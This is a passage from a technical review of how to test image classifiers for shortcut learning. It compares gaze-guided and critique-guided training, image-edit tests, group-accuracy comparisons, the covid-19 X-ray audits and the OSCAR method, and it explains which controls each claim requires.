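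But the networks without gaze had a disadvantage, because the researchers trained only their final part. In all the gaze-guided networks, they had trained the main part too. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of gaze from the effect of this extra training. The extra training cannot by itself explain why networks guided by pooled gaze did better than those guided by a single reader's gaze, since both had it. However, pooling also provided three to eight times as many masked copies.

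The number of copies doesn't fully explain the gain either, since the five radiologists supplied 68% more copies than the three residents but the gain from theirs was slightly smaller. Varied masks may still help just by showing the network many different versions of the same 80 X-rays. Random masks or gaze from a different patient's X-ray would have tested this, but none of the 13 configurations used either.

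The results also depended on the architecture. With gaze from all eight readers, macro F1 rose by 7.8 to 14.8 points for the five convolutional networks but hardly changed for the Swin transformer. The ordinary vision transformer got worse on all seven measures. Kittisut and colleagues suggest that copies of 80 X-rays are too little data for large transformers.

The study's closest test for shortcuts is its use of X-rays from two other collections, because a cue specific to the training hospital should stop working elsewhere. All the pooled groups improved AUC on the first collection, but on the second, none differed significantly from the networks trained without gaze. The radiologist whose gaze helped most at the original hospital ranked last of the eight readers on both outside collections. The study did not measure whether the trained networks' maps agreed better with gaze, so it cannot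 link the gains to better agreement.

### Mismatched gaze as a control

Knights included a control when he tuned a vision transformer on human gaze. He trained a second copy on the same gaze maps but paired each photograph with another photograph's map. This copy could learn where people usually look, but not what they looked at in a particular photograph. The attention of the copy trained on correctly matched maps was closer to human gaze on all five measures, so that copy had learned more than a general tendency such as focusing on the centre.

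Some of the change still came from general viewing habits. Human viewers attended more to people and animals than to inanimate objects, by 0.077 on Knights' scale. The difference was 0.021 for the original transformer, 0.025 for the copy trained on mismatched maps and 0.029 for the copy trained on matched maps. About half of the small increase therefore appeared even when the gaze maps came from other photographs.

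The unchanged accuracy follows largely from how Knights trained the model. He minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where KL is the divergence between the gaze map and the attention rollout map. The other term penalises changes in the final vector of the class token, which the transformer uses to choose its answer. The objective thus rewards the transformer for changing its map while keeping its answers. If the original answers relied on a background shortcut, this term would tend to preserve that reliance.

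One of Knights' test sets, ObjectNet, controls for background, rotation and viewpoint. The tuned transformer's accuracy on it was practically the same as the original's, although a model that had stopped relying on backgrounds might be expected to do better. Knights did not plant a shortcut or look for one, so this result does not rule out a change in reliance on some other cue.

The same approach failed with a ResNet-50. The correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that a transformer's separate attention weights let training redirect attention without damaging what the network has learned. The map methods may also matter, because rollout depends only on the attention weights, whereas Grad-CAM depends on the class score and may be harder to change without changing the answers.

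### Critiques and rewards for vision-language models

Marking irrelevant regions in every image takes experts a long time. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues) uses a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to do it instead. An expert writes a short description of how to recognise each class. Software then divides the classifier's map into clusters of important pixels, and GPT-4o judges whether each cluster covers something relevant. The pixels in the clusters it judges irrelevant become the marked pixels in Ross and colleagues' loss.

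They tested this on knee X-rays with hospital tags on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones in the training set. The test set had equal numbers of every combination of tag and diagnosis, so the tag no longer predicted the disease. Accuracy on the combination where the classifier did worst rose by 16 percentage points, averaged over seven training runs, with no loss of overall accuracy. It also rose significantly on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured bandages had been far more common beside benign lesions. Because these tests removed the correlation between the shortcut and the diagnosis, they are better evidence that the model relies less on the shortcut than a change in its attention maps would be.

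The quality of the critique made a difference, as these results for the knee X-rays show:

| Vision-language model | Rejected clusters that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Gains were larger when the critiques were more accurate, as we would expect if the location of the penalty mattered. But the classifier improved by 9 points even when most of the rejected clusters contained no tag. The correct rejections may have been enough to produce this gain, or penalising gradients may help somewhat wherever the penalty falls. Training with randomly rejected clusters would show how much of the gain came from the critique.

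The penalty also needs the right weight. Koebler and colleagues tried different weights on handwritten digits with a grey square in the corner. Accuracy rose as they increased the weight, then collapsed when the penalty outweighed the loss term for correct answers. They also acknowledge that location does not always separate valid features from spurious ones. For example, a critic that accepts or rejects whole regions cannot remove a shortcut based on the colour of a lesion.

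Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained the vision-language model itself, using agreement as a reward. Their model writes out its reasoning before answering a question about a picture. For each response, they compute a map of the image regions that contributed to the answer through the written reasoning, then measure the share of the map that lies inside boxes drawn by people. This is the relevance mass. The total reward is

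$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{saliency}},$$

where the accuracy and format rewards are 0 or 1, and the saliency reward is the relevance mass.

A correctly formatted response gets a reward of 2.3 if its answer is right and 30% of its saliency map is inside the boxes, and 1.9 if its answer is wrong and 90% of the map is inside. So accuracy usually matters more. But the training method samples eight responses to each question and standardises their rewards within the group. If all eight are correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only in the saliency term, and standardising can turn even small differences in the map into a strong training signal.

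Gong and colleagues report better performance and more faithful reasoning. They treat a high share inside the boxes as a sign of faithfulness, although it measures agreement with people. They chose a map method that needs no extra passes through the network, and they acknowledge that it may be less faithful than slower methods. The method counts only what each image patch contributes directly to the output, because earlier research found indirect contributions to be minor.

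After training, the map may no longer show which parts of the image the model relies on. If information from the background first moves to a patch inside the box and contributes to the answer from there, the map attributes that contribution to the patch inside the box. The reward favors moving information this way. Gong and colleagues found that the map did well on deletion and insertion tests with the standard version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but a model trained on the reward needs to be tested separately.

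### What a training study has to report

To show that matching the human reference reduced reliance on a shortcut, a study needs accuracy on images where the cue no longer predicts the label. It also needs a control that receives the same training with uninformative references. If $a_0$, $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the accuracies on such images after ordinary training, training with random references and training with human references, the gain splits into two parts:

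$$a_H - a_0 = \underbrace{(a_R - a_0)}_{\text{any reference}} + \underbrace{(a_H - a_R)}_{\text{human information}}.$$

HINT produced a total gain of 8.1 points. Random cues produced a gain of 8.0 points, so the human information accounted for 0.1 points. A study that reports only $a_H - a_0$ would attribute all 8.1 points to the human information.

Researchers should also report accuracy on images where the cue still works. The gap between that accuracy and accuracy on images where the cue fails can shrink just because the model has become worse at the easier images. In the HINT experiment, the gap between training and test accuracy fell by 18.2 points, from 43.9 to 25.7, but 10.1 of those points came from lower training accuracy.

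Each control rules out a different explanation for an apparent success:

| What to report | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the cue's correlation intact and broken | Only the map changed |
| The same training with random references | Any penalty or masking would have helped |
| The same training with references from other images | The model learned only where people usually look |
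| The same amount of training on unmasked images | Extra training caused the gain |
| Agreement measured with a map method not used in training | The model exploited a weakness of one method |

The controls should match the guided model in the number of training images, the parts of the network that training updates and the effort put into choosing settings. Training should also be repeated with different random seeds, especially when a few test images can account for the whole gain. If training with human references gives higher accuracy than training with random ones only on images where the shortcut still predicts the label, the human references may have improved the classifier without making it less reliant on the shortcut.

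## Tests that change the image or compare models

A developer can test any classifier for reliance on a shortcut by changing a feature and observing the output, whether or not its attention map agrees with a human reference. If $a$ is the accuracy on the original images and $a_e$ the accuracy after an edit, the drop in accuracy is $a - a_e$. The editing itself may cause some of this drop, because a model can misclassify an image with a greyed-out patch regardless of what the patch covers. Comparing natural images avoids this problem, but the developer then needs enough images in which the suspected cue and the label disagree.

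### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect that overlap misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or blur the reference region | The model still gets the answer right without the object | The hole may keep the object's outline |
| Remove everything else | The model needs the surroundings, although its map falls on the object | An object on plain grey is unlike any training image |
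| Swap the background | Reliance on the setting, even if each part of it contributes little | Visible edges, wrong lighting or wrong scale |
| Recolour the object | Reliance on colour inside the reference region | The new colour may be impossible for that object |
| Insert the suspected cue | Reliance on a cue that is missing from the scored images | Any added patch might change the output |
| Compare groups where cue and label disagree | How many errors the shortcut causes on real images | One group may simply be harder |

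Removing the suspected cue can be less informative than removing the valid evidence. In the earlier example of a network that outputs $\max(\text{horse}, \text{tag})$, erasing the tag doesn't change the output if the horse is clearly visible, but erasing the horse shows that the network can classify the picture from the tag alone.

Recolouring can reveal some in-region shortcuts, but it needs a control that uses the same software. In an invented example, a classifier recognises 95% of red apples, 90% after the software shifts them to another shade of red, and 40% after it turns them green. Editing alone lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the change from red to green lowers it by another 50. Turning the apples blue would be less informative, because real apples aren't blue.

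Inserted cues also need a control. The spurious score counts class changes after a cue is inserted, but some of those changes might occur with any added object. Inserting a blank patch of the same size in the same place would show how many.

A weak edit can also fail to show that a model relies on a feature. Hinns and Martens warn that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with large modern image models. If accuracy stays the same after a region is blurred, the model may not need that region, or it may still recognise what the region contains.

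### A control edit in basketball videos

Tian and Cohen (2026), in *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM*, trained a video network to sort basketball shots into eight classes. They suspected it might use the scoreboard or the crowd, so they looked at Grad-CAM maps for 20 clips. The maps mostly highlighted the shooter and the area around the net, but they also highlighted the crowd in three of the five three-point shots.

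They then blurred a central square of 60×60 pixels in all 1,121 test clips, and accuracy fell 25.6 points, from 69.3% to 43.7%. As a control, they blurred a square of the same size in a random place. Accuracy still fell to 50.9%, only 7.2 points above the result for the central blur. Without this control, they might have attributed the whole drop to the content of the central region.

The control is also flawed, because the random squares overlap the central one. The network's input frames were 112×112 pixels. If Tian and Cohen blurred the clips at that size, every random square shared at least 34×34 pixels, or 32% of its area, with the central square. The average overlap was about 61% if all positions were equally likely. If the harm from blurring depended only on how much of the central square was blurred, and was proportional to it, a random square would cause a drop of about 16 points,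 close to the 18.4 they measured. The 7.2 points may therefore understate how much the network relied on the centre. A border about 9 pixels wide would have been a better control, because it has the same area as the central square and doesn't overlap it.

Tian and Cohen conclude that the network relies on task-relevant regions, but acknowledge that the central blur does not separate the player, ball, net and background. The result therefore shows only that something in the middle of the frame matters, as the maps had already suggested. Blurring the scoreboard or the crowd would have tested the suspected shortcuts directly, but they leave that to future work.

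### Noise on core and spurious features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) is an early large test set for this kind of edit. It marks *core* features, which are always part of the object, separately from *spurious* features, which only tend to appear with it.

They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and, for each of 232 ImageNet classes, chose the five units in its second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class. Five crowd workers viewed the images that activated each unit most strongly, with heatmaps, and decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, they judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such unit. The heatmaps then served as masks on 65 images per unit, so nobody had to outline the features by hand. In a second study, workers confirmed that 152 of the 160 spurious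 units highlighted the same feature in the most and least strongly activating of those 65 images.

To test another model, Singla and Feizi add noise where the mask $m$ is high:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m),$$

where $z$ is random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. They chose noise over black patches because ordinary ImageNet models have not been trained on pictures with black regions, so a drop in accuracy could come from the patch itself.

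A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks) in the test. Adding noise to any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding noise to core features such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6%. A box drawn around the duck would include some water, so measuring how much the model's attention overlaps with the box could miss this reliance on water.

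For 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. This count probably overstates the problem, because a class needs only one such pair of features to be included, and 20% of 65 images is only 13 images. But the pattern also appears across the whole dataset, where four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

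"Spurious" in this dataset also covers more than shortcuts. Water counts as spurious because it is not part of a duck, but it may be reasonable evidence for one. The masks can also miss shortcuts, since they come from one adversarially trained network and other networks may use different features. Singla and Feizi note that their method may not find cues without a location, such as a person's gender. Noise also disturbs fine texture more than overall colour, so a network that recognised the water by its colour could pass the test.

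### Accuracy where the cue and the label disagree

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto land or water scenes from another. In their training set, 98% of the birds had the matching background. The test set broke this correlation by including equal numbers of all four combinations of bird type and background. Every picture in both sets is a composite, so pasted edges cannot explain why a network does worse on one combination than on another.

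They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations in this dataset and four others. They also trained a second network on balanced or nearly balanced data. The table gives the gaps for ResNet-50 in percentage points.

| Task | Cue | Trained on biased data | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type (Waterbirds) | Background | 24 | 3 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 28 | 5 |
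| Pleural effusion (CheXpert) | Sex | 41 | 12 |
| Melanoma (ISIC2019) | Source collection | 25 | 11 |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | Medical centre | 40 | 28 |

The last column is the control. For tumour tissue, a network trained on nearly balanced data still had a gap of 28 points, so the correlation in the training data does not explain the whole 40-point gap. Some centres' images may be harder to classify, or the control network may also rely on differences between centres. For birds, almost the entire gap disappeared in the control.

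Group comparisons can detect a model's reliance on a cue that is missing from the test images, while an attention map may miss it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep and none of a cow. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. On one misclassified picture, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so an agreement score would have been reassuring.

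Bacha and George found the square by looking at training images instead. For each one, they calculated how the network's weights would change to fit it better, and compared that change with the one that would fit the misclassified picture. The training images with the most similar changes were of sheep with the square. They then computed which pixels of those images affected the similarity most, and the map highlighted the square. A developer could use this method to find a cue that nobody suspected, then insert it into ordinary pictures to confirm that the network relies on it.

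### Auditing covid-19 classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited classifiers that seemed to detect covid-19 on chest X-rays. They combined saliency maps with data from hospitals not in the training data. A journal version followed in 2021.

They had reason to suspect a shortcut before they computed any map. Few X-rays of covid-19 patients were available early in the pandemic. If all the positive images come from one collection and all the negative ones from another, any difference between the collections predicts the label perfectly. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, Janizek calls this worst-case confounding and explains that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

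The audit started with a model typical of those in dozens of published studies. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers varied this design slightly to produce hundreds of models, then applied them to new datasets and saw performance drop. They tried to identify the shortcuts only after seeing this drop. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that the researchers used explanation methods and generative adversarial networks, which can create altered images. Achara and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that classifiers exploit text and markers for the left or right side of the body.

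The external data and the maps each made up for a weakness in the other. Accuracy can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut, such as milder cases, but the maps highlighted evidence unrelated to the disease. The drop in accuracy showed that the models' performance did not carry over to the external data, which the maps could not establish because a marker that stands out on a map might have little effect on accuracy.

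DeGrave and colleagues point out that shortcuts may also work at a new hospital, so good performance there would not have shown that the models were free of them. If a model relies only on a marker that agrees with the diagnosis on a fraction $q$ of the new hospital's images, its accuracy there is also $q$. If both hospitals use the marker in the same way, $q$ might be 0.95 and the model would seem to generalise. External data therefore tests for a particular shortcut only if the cue predicts the label less well in the new data.

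Comparing a classifier's attention with a mask of the lungs could reveal that it used text at the edge of an X-ray, but not that it used the sharpness of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for such cues in the data, using classifiers that each detect one kind of cue. If a sharpness detector can separate covid-19 images from the rest, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that dataset. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Finding a shortcut in the data shows only that a model could learn it. A researcher could test whether a model did learn to use sharpness by changing the sharpness of the test images and measuring the effect.

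### OSCAR: comparing three models

Sometimes nobody can mark the valid evidence or the cue, as with a patient's sex in a brain scan. OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the human reference with maps from two other models. It has six steps:

1. Train a *balanced model* for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, does not predict the label. Train an *attribute model* on the same images to predict the attribute itself. The third model is the one under audit.
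2. Compute a map from each model for every test image.
3. Divide the images into regions, average each map within each region, and rank the regions by importance.
4. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking of regions per model.
5. Measure how similar the audited model's ranking is to the attribute model's after removing what the balanced model's ranking explains.
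6. Map how much each region contributes to that similarity.

The measure in step 5 is a partial correlation. If $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between the audited model and the attribute model, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are their correlations with the balanced model,

$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r_{TB} = 0.8$ and $r_{SB} = 0.6$. If $r_{TS} = 0.48$, the partial correlation is 0, because the audited model and the model that predicts sex are only as similar as we would expect from what each shares with the balanced model. If $r_{TS} = 0.80$, the partial correlation is 0.67, so the two models share something beyond what the balanced model accounts for.

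Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models that had almost certainly learned a shortcut. In the portraits and chest X-rays, the attribute matched the label in 99.5% of the training images. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour and gender in portraits, 0.76 to 0.92 for pleural effusion and sex in X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. Retraining on the portraits with different random seeds gave similar results.

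High values for such biased models would mean little if OSCAR also gave high values for unbiased ones. The researchers therefore gradually increased the share of training images that broke the correlation to 40%. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose, and the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits. This is good evidence that the measure responds to the strength of a shortcut.

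The researchers also used these region maps to guide the corrections that had worked well on the portraits but hardly at all on the X-rays. As a control, they moved the maps' values to the wrong places. With these misplaced values, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on the portraits stayed at 21% on average, so the large gain depended on location. On the X-rays, the misplaced values gave 21% with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the gain of about 4 points with the correct maps could be chance.

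OSCAR's significance tests are probably too optimistic because they shuffle the regions as if each were independent. A ResNet-50 Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells, and the researchers divided these images into more regions than that, so neighbouring regions share values. The method also depends on faithful maps and on images aligned so that the same region shows the same part of the body. Two models that use different features in the same region would also wrongly appear to share a shortcut.

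OSCAR also requires someone to suspect an attribute and have labels for it. With those labels, a developer can already measure worst-group accuracy, which is more direct evidence of harm. OSCAR also indicates where the shortcut might be.

### Ranking named parts

A cue that moves around is hard to find with fixed regions. The rankings of named parts in which Hinns and Martens found the watermark avoid this problem. They call the method *segment attribution tables*. A segmentation model finds the parts in each image, and the score of part $i$ is its average value on the model map $A$:

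$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_p M_{i,p}\,A_p,$$

where $M_{i,p}$ is 1 if pixel $p$ belongs to part $i$, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the part. The researchers take the absolute value of this average and combine the results over many images. In one of their watermark experiments, the watermark averaged 0.0135 per pixel and the mane 0.0051, so the watermark ranked higher wherever it appeared.

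Averaging before taking the absolute value can rank a part last even if it contains strong evidence both for and against a class. For example, if half of the part has a value of 0.3 and the other half −0.3, the average is zero.

Hinns and Martens also compared two networks on photographs of actions such as climbing and fishing. In the original training set, each action nearly always came with one setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. They trained the second network on additional pictures in other settings, with random cropping and flipping. For all three actions they show, the person was more important to the second network's predictions than to the first's, and cues such as rock and water were generally less important. But the person ranked first in only one of the six rankings (one per action for each network). A comparison with a less biased model can show that a shortcut has weakened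 while both models still rely on it.

### Shortcuts that affect only some images

OSCAR's single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a cue that affects only some images. In a 2026 study, Achara and colleagues therefore calculate the partial correlation for each image, as well as a second one between the audited and balanced models after removing what the attribute model explains. They map the regions behind each correlation, which gives two maps per image. An algorithm then finds patterns that recur in these pairs of maps, and the researchers call these patterns *shortcut groups*.

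A vision transformer that predicted hair colour misclassified nine of the ten portraits that best fitted one group. Nine of the ten showed men, and eight showed people with blond hair. To test whether such groups help an auditor, the researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half. The top fifth of the ranking contained much more than a fifth of the errors. The groups are therefore useful for choosing images to inspect, although errors can have causes other than the shortcut.

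The researchers then covered 12.5% of each image: the cells most closely linked to the shortcut, the cells most closely linked to the task, or random cells outside the shortcut regions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the gap between the best and worst combinations, using maps averaged over shortcut groups. A negative number means the gap shrank.

| Network and dataset | Original gap | Shortcut cells | Task cells | Random cells |
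|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Transformer, chest X-rays | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Transformer, Waterbirds | 41.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |

In the top row, covering the shortcut cells helped only slightly more than covering random cells. For the transformer on X-rays, covering random cells did as much damage as covering the task cells. The task-cell result is clearer on Waterbirds, where covering those cells did far more damage than covering random ones. Covering the shortcut cells on Waterbirds did not reduce the gap, perhaps because most of the background was still visible. Achara and colleagues call these tests inconclusive because masking makes the images unlike the training data.

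Changing features inside the networks worked better. For the transformer on X-rays, weakening shortcut features and strengthening task features reduced the gap by 12.8 points, and repeated rounds reduced it by 20.3 points with almost no change in accuracy. The control with shuffled locations tested only the weakening step, so it does not show how much of the reduction depended on strengthening features in the right places.

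A region's contribution to these maps is the product of two deviations from the expected rank, one for each model. If both models rank a region 1.5 standard deviations higher than expected, the product is 2.25, and it is the same if both rank the region 1.5 standard deviations lower. A bright spot on a shortcut map can therefore mark a region that both models rank low.

### An order for the tests

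A developer can combine these tests with an agreement score as follows:

1. Write down what counts as valid evidence and where people will use the model. List cues that might differ between classes, such as the source, scanner, text, devices, background and sharpness, and check which of them predict the label.
2. Compute the agreement score for each class with at least two map methods. Compare it with chance, with the reference maps of other images and with an untrained copy of the network.
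3. Inspect the images with the lowest scores, including those that the model classified correctly, and some with high scores. Add anything suspicious on the maps to the list of cues.
4. For each cue, compare accuracy on natural images where it agrees with the label and where it does not. If possible, compare the gap with that of a model trained on balanced data.
5. If there are too few such images, insert or remove the cue, swap the background or recolour the object, each time with a matched control edit. Also remove the valid evidence, in case the cue is redundant.
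6. Test the model on data from a new source, after checking whether each cue still predicts the label there.

The agreement score enters in step 2, and its job is to suggest what to test next. The results of steps 4 and 5 overrule it in both directions:

| Agreement score | Result of the direct tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | Accuracy falls when the cue and label disagree, by more than in the control | The model relies on the cue, and the score was false reassurance |
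| Low | Accuracy holds for a cue that the maps highlight | The score was a false alarm about that cue |
| Low | Nobody can name a cue to test | The warning stands until the model has passed tests on new data |
| High | Accuracy holds for every listed cue | The model has passed for those cues only |

If an edited image and a natural one give different answers, the natural one should usually count for more, provided that the groups are comparable and large enough. With $n$ images in each group and an accuracy of about $a$ in both, the standard error of the gap is

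$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy gap between two groups is 3.6 points with 250 images per group and 11.3 points with 25. With 25 images per group, a model could therefore have a true gap of 20 points and show almost none in the test.
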